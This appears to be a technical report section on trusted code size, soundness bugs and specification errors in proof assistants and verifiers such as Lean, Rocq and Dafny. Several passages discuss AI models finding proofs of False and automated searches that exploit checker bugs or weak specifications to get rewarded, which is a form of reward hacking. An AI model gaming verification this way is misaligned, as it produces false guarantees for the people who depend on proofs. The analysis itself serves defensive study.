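- Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports on a project with 1,276 translated statements. AI models produced verified translations of 97% without help. People spent about two days on six very difficult statements, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimated that people alone would have needed 2.5 years of work for the verification.
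- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes an automated workflow that produced more than 1,200 Lean theorems about three codebases with almost no human labor. It also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

None of these projects compared Lean and Dafny on the same task, and the estimates of human effort come from the people who ran them. Better models also make Dafny proofs easier to produce, so the evidence does not show that the gap in effort between the two has closed. But a full proof that takes several times as much work as a Dafny proof may be worthwhile if the extra work is machine time and not years of expert labor.

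A kernel also matters more for machine-written proofs than for proofs written by honest users. For small programs without shared mutable references, Velvet already offers much of Dafny's convenience, and users can reject any proof that relies on the solver. Teams still have a reason to use Dafny or Verus for programs that Velvet can't handle.

A kernel cannot correct a bad specification. Feng and colleagues found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks for verified code, VERINA and CLEVER. They also describe a faulty AI-written specification for a program that decides whether an array is a rotated sorted list. The draft required the array to have this property whenever the program returned "true", but did not require the program to return "true" for every such array. A program that always returned "false" would therefore have passed. Their system caught the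 error by trying other outputs for the array [1, 2, 3] and finding that the specification accepted "false" as well as "true".

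## What lines of trusted code say about risk

A common argument for Lean, Rocq and Isabelle is that they require trusting less code. Zhao and colleagues make this argument by contrasting Dafny's large trusted computing base with Lean's small kernel, but they give no line counts. Published counts cover only some parts of the six systems and follow different counting rules.

### What people have counted

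*Agora* gives 532,000 lines for Z3, close to the figure that Shah and colleagues published in 2026. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), an overview of the project now called MetaRocq, puts Rocq's kernel at about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C for the bytecode evaluator. The higher estimate for Lean is a guess by van Doorn in reply to Dvořák in *Trusted codebase size* (2025). Adams, in a 2012 discussion with Schmalz and colleagues, put most LCF-style kernels at a few thousand lines of ML but gave no separate figure for Isabelle.

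A dash marks a gap.

| System | Part | Lines | Source and date | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Translation and prelude | — | — | — |
| Dafny | Boogie | over 30,000 | Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2021 | The whole tool, in C# |
| Verus | Translation, prelude and vstd | — | — | — |
| F* | Type checker, encoding and prelude | — | — | — |
| Dafny, Verus and F* | Z3 | 532,000 | *Agora*, 2024 | The whole solver |
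| Dafny, Verus and F* | Z3 | 519,367 | Shah and colleagues, 2026 | The whole solver |
| Lean | Official kernel | about 20,000 | van Doorn, in Dvořák, 2025 | A guess, with no list of files |
| Lean | Official kernel | "a couple of thousand" | Böving, cited in 2024 | C++ code, with no list of files |
| Rocq | Kernel | 18,000 | Tabareau and colleagues, 2025 | Treatment of C code and comments unclear |
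| Rocq | Kernel | about 30,000 | *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, 2021 | OCaml, plus C for the bytecode evaluator |
| Isabelle | Kernel | — | — | — |

Even a tiny kernel has no agreed size. *Developments in Formal Proofs* puts the kernel of HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle/HOL, at about 400 lines, while Adams said 500, "depending on exactly how you count". Counts differ more when they include different things. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reports a trusted base of under 2,700 lines for a system that checks machine code. That total includes the logic and the definition of "safe" as well as the checker, whereas the HOL Light figures leave out the user's specification.

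For Rocq, including the C code raises the total from about 20,000 lines to 30,000. A developer in the forum discussion *Coq trusted kernel code size* would also count the parts of two general-purpose library folders that `coqchk` needs. Debian's source package for version 8.20.0 has 234,429 lines of ML, but these include tactics and much other code whose output the kernel checks. Counting OCaml's compiler and runtime would add more lines.

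Library axioms add few lines but can add a lot of risk. The Verus page table came with 1,117 trusted lines, not counting those in vstd. Lean's three standard axioms take up almost no space, but a Lean proof that uses `native_decide` also relies on the whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that known bugs in native code generation and in replaced definitions have produced proofs of `False`.

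Counting compilers also narrows the gap between the two designs. Suppose a solver has 500,000 lines, a proof checker has 5,000, and both depend on a compiler and runtime of 300,000 lines. The solver is 100 times as large as the checker, but adding the compiler and runtime to both brings the totals to 800,000 and 305,000 lines, a ratio of only 2.6.

Those 300,000 lines may still be much safer than an equal amount of solver code. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, Rocq's developers had never had to blame OCaml's compiler for an inconsistency. Translating verified programs to OCaml to run them adds a large compiler to the trusted code, but Monniaux and Boulmé point out that everyday use tests that compiler far more thoroughly than it would test a small code generator built for a few projects. Trusting the small generator could therefore be riskier, even though it has less code.

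### A model with made-up numbers

A simple estimate of the number of soundness bugs in a component is

B = L × d × s

where L is its size in thousands of lines, d is the number of defects per thousand lines, and s is the share of defects that can make the tool accept something false.

Suppose the solver has 500,000 lines of code, the checker has 5,000, and both have one defect per thousand lines. Let s be the share of defects that are soundness bugs. We assume s is 0.2 for the solver because many solver bugs cause crashes or timeouts. In Winterer's campaign, about a quarter of the bugs were soundness bugs, including wrong "satisfiable" answers. We assume s is 0.4 for the checker because a larger share of its code decides whether to accept a proof. Under these assumptions, the solver has 100 soundness bugs and the checker has two.

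A given proof will rarely trigger any of the bugs in the trusted code. Let B be the number of those bugs, and let t be the chance that a particular bug lets a particular false claim through, taken here as one in ten million. The tool then accepts that false claim with a probability of about B × t.

A verdict can be false only if the claim was false to begin with. If a tenth of the claims that people submit are false, and the tool accepts all the true ones, the share of false verdicts is about

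(0.1 × B × t) / 0.9

A program that searches for bugs can submit many false claims. If it makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − B × t)^N.

| | Solver, 500,000 lines | Checker, 5,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bugs | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of accepting one false claim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Share of false verdicts in honest use | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 45 million |
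| At least one success in 100,000 false claims | 63% | 2% |
| At least one success in 10 million false claims | almost 100% | 86% |

The checker is 50 times safer for an honest user, but it offers little protection after ten million attempts. A program that learns from its failures would need fewer attempts.

Only a checker with no reachable soundness bug can withstand an unlimited search. If bugs occur independently, the chance of having none is e^(−B), where B is the expected number of such bugs. That chance is about 14% when B is two. For a 500-line checker with the same defect rates, B is 0.2 and the chance is 82%. At these rates, a kernel has to be very small, not just smaller than others, to be likely to have no such bug.

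*Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) argues that HOL Light's kernel probably has no bugs, partly because it is small and partly because researchers have formally verified it. Yet Adams wrote in 2012 that he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of ML, without leaving a trace in the system's record. His method exploited the programming language around the kernel rather than a mistake in the kernel's logic.

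### Chains and second checkers

When every link in a chain must work, the chance that the chain fails is at most the sum of the links' failure probabilities. Suppose that, out of a million false claims, Dafny's translation would let through four, Boogie one and Z3 ten. Dafny would then accept at most 15, and possibly fewer, since two links might fail on the same claim. A perfect proof checker for Z3's answers would lower that maximum to five, but no improvement to the solver could prevent the errors from the translation and Boogie.

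Two checkers that must both accept a proof can do much better. If each accepts one false claim in 5 million and their failures are independent, both accept the same false claim once in 25 trillion. But suppose a fraction c of each checker's failures has a cause that affects both. If p is the chance that one checker fails, the chance that both do is

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

With c = 1%, this is about one in 500 million, or 50,000 times the risk under independence. With c = 10%, it is about one in 50 million. Most of this risk comes from shared failures, so a second checker reduces the risk roughly 100-fold in the first case and tenfold in the second. A third checker with the same weakness reduces it almost no further.

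Two systems can have the same error because they share copied code or because their developers misread the logic's rules in the same way. Adams pointed out that readers can also misunderstand a theorem in both systems if each makes different variables look identical, even when both checked the proof correctly.

Lean's bugs from the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of c. Four of the eight were known to survive export to a separate checker. According to Lean's release notes for 4.33.0, also running a checker such as nanoda protects against the exportable bugs fixed in that version. Of the two exportable bugs fixed later in August, nanoda caught one and shared the other. Four bugs, one of them shared, are far too small a sample for a reliable estimate, but they do not support assuming that c is close to zero.

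Independence also protects less against an attacker, who can put exploits for two unrelated bugs into one proof, as Kumar did in his disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Separate implementations do catch accidental errors. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (2024) describes Dynamo, a tool that checks whether compiled machine code behaves like the compiler's intermediate version of the program. Its developers found a soundness bug in the SMT solver Yices because other solvers gave a different answer.

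About 70,000 of Dynamo's roughly 400,000 lines are trusted, but its developers rarely encountered soundness bugs over several person-years of work. One reason is that Dynamo uses separate code to translate the program before and after compilation into a common form. An error in one translator usually makes the two versions look different, so the proof fails. A bad compilation would look correct only if both translators had matching errors. In the model, this design lowers s without removing any code.

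### The model against the record

Only three components have both a substantial bug count and some estimate of their size:

| Component | Soundness bugs | Period | Lines | Bugs per year | Bugs per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 395 | July 2019 to July 2024 | 519,000 | 79 | 0.8 |
| Rocq's kernel | 49 | 2004 to 2024 | 30,000 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Lean's official kernel | 8 | July 22 to August 21, 2026 | 20,000 | 8 in one month | 0.4 |

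These rows are not strictly comparable. Z3's total includes wrong "satisfiable" answers. Rocq's includes only fixed bugs, some of which were in library axioms or other code outside the 30,000 lines. One of Lean's eight bugs was in the runtime. If Lean's kernel really had 2,000 lines, the last figure would be 4 instead of 0.4. Too many of the numbers are missing for Dafny, Verus, F* and Isabelle as complete systems.

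Size partly predicts the number of reported soundness bugs. Z3 is about 17 times as large as Rocq's kernel and has about eight times as many. But there is no sign that a line of kernel code is safer than a line of solver code. A larger share of a kernel's defects than of a solver's can cause false acceptance, and kernels contain difficult code written for speed, such as Rocq's evaluators and Isabelle's multithreading.

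A fixed defect rate therefore gives poor predictions. In an online note, pqnelson similarly assumes that each line has a 2% chance of containing a bug, and concludes that less code is better. At that rate, Rocq's kernel would contain about 600 bugs of all kinds and HOL Light's about eight.

The Lean figures also show why bugs per year can mislead. In July 2026, more people were searching Lean's kernel for bugs, and they had better tools, including the kind of general-purpose AI that had found seven proofs of False in Rocq that March. The count rose for that reason, not because the kernel had become worse.

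The number of reported soundness bugs depends on how many exist and what share of them people have found. If people have found 2% of the 100 soundness bugs in one system and all four in another, the first system has fewer reported bugs, two compared with four, even though it has more bugs.

Very few people may find most of the bugs. Three developers (Gaëtan Gilbert, Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot) found or helped find 11 of the 17 bugs in the sections of Rocq's list on unfixed bugs, typing rules and modules. If they had worked on something else, the list might be shorter, but more bugs would remain in the kernel. The developer in *Coq trusted kernel code size* also mentions that only a few people regularly examine the implementation.

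More users would help expose some bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no error in Rocq's extraction to OCaml that could make CompCert produce wrong code, but CompCert was perhaps the only major project that used extraction, so few people would have come across such an error. More people writing ordinary proofs would be much less likely to expose bugs that require strange input. According to Lean's notes for 4.34.0, all three of the Lean bugs that Selsam found with OpenAI's models needed deliberately constructed input.

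Old code has had more time for people to find its bugs, but that helps only if they examine the right parts. In version 8.19.0, Rocq began to put wrong relevance marks on some definitions. These marks record whether the kernel may ignore a term's content when it compares expressions. The developers fixed the error in 8.19.1, but `coqchk`, a second checker, had failed to check such marks on constants since version 8.10. A gap like this can go unnoticed for years while the main program gives the second checker only correct input.

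Finding and fixing eight bugs made Lean safer. It is also evidence that the kernel had more bugs than its earlier record suggested, so the remaining risk could still be higher than people believed in June. Finding no bugs in a long, well-funded search would be much better evidence of safety than having a short list of known bugs without a search.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The checker is only one place where a verified system can go wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, which was verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which were verified in Coq. All three keep copies of data on several servers.

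Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false. They then tested the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols that keep the servers consistent.

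They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Interface code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet (Dafny) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi (Coq) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar (Coq) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 11 | 3 |

The interface code connects a verified program to the network and disk. Chapar's proof assumed that every message between servers would arrive exactly once, but the interface used UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old data. Verdi's interface erased its saved state before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The study also puts another Verdi bug in this group. Code generated from a verified function ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

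IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and Dafny still verified the program. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include the requirement. Chapar's specification had a simpler error, in which a test checked a condition and then asserted the same condition, so the assertion could never fail.

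Two of the tool bugs combined to produce false verdicts. IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of Z3 and 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed. Dafny then printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. NuBuild, the build program, stopped reading after the summary, so it reported every program as verified, including one that asserted `false`. The fix was to look for the crash message first. The third bug made Dafny report success when a run was interrupted on Linux or macOS, because Boogie did not handle that type of interruption.

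None of the three tool bugs in this study was in the code that reasons about proofs, although Irfan and colleagues cite the study for soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier. The faulty specifications, interfaces and supporting tools typically had only a few hundred lines each, so anyone checking the largest trusted components first would have started in the wrong places.

However, the study cannot show that Z3 or Coq's kernel was safer than the interface code, because Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers.

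They found no mistakes in the verified protocols, while a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs. Their explanation matches the model. A verified component can violate its intended behavior only if the developers make a mistake in the program and an error in the specification or verifier hides that mistake.

### Do specification errors matter more?

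Fonseca and colleagues found two specification errors, three tool errors and 11 interface bugs. The first two counts alone do not support Paulson's view that specification errors do more damage than soundness bugs. But the interface bugs also came from wrong assumptions about how the program's surroundings behave, and including them gives 13 such errors against three in the tools. None of the three tool errors was in a proof checker or solver.

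HACL* and libcrux have likewise had errors in specifications, supporting code and skipped proofs, but there is no known case of F* accepting a false claim about them.

*7% of mistakes in Coq proofs go undetected* (Jones, 2019) discusses an experiment that deliberately altered Coq developments. Verification still succeeded in 6.82% of cases. This does not mean that Coq's kernel failed, because an altered program can still satisfy a weak specification, and some alterations may be harmless. The figure is far higher than any plausible rate of accidental kernel failures.

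Monniaux and Boulmé explain why a Coq bug is so unlikely to accidentally hide an error in CompCert. A developer would have to trigger the bug by mistake, in code that looked normal to reviewers, and the compiler error it hid would have to be rare enough to escape testing.

That argument assumes that developers are honest. Adams replied to Paulson in 2012 that contractors under commercial pressure might one day exploit soundness bugs. A program that searches for accepted proofs could exploit them on a much larger scale.

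Suppose one specification in ten is defective, about the rate that Feng and colleagues found in two benchmarks. In this rough model, with the numbers used above, the chance of getting a false claim past the solver reaches 10% after about 10,500 attempts, and past the checker after about 530,000. Beyond those points, a soundness bug is a more likely source of a false result than a specification error, if the number of specification errors that matter stays the same.

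An automated search can find weak specifications as well as bugs in a checker. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that made random changes to IronFleet and kept those that Dafny still accepted. When told which function to change and how many changes to make, the tool took an average of 377, 18 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to disable the protection against repeated requests. For newly written software, a program rewarded for passing verification may well find a gap in the specification before it finds a bug in the checker.

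Soundness bugs are a larger danger than specification errors when the statement is short and many people have already examined it. The statements of the Collatz conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem leave little room for error, so a program that cannot find a valid proof or disproof has to exploit a flaw in the checker or the software around it to get one accepted. Soundness bugs also do wider damage, because a proof of False can be reused to prove any theorem, while the gap in IronFleet's specification affects the servers built to it.

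For AI training, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends building the strictest available checks into the reward and keeping the exact proof behind each reward, so that it can be checked again if the checker is later repaired.
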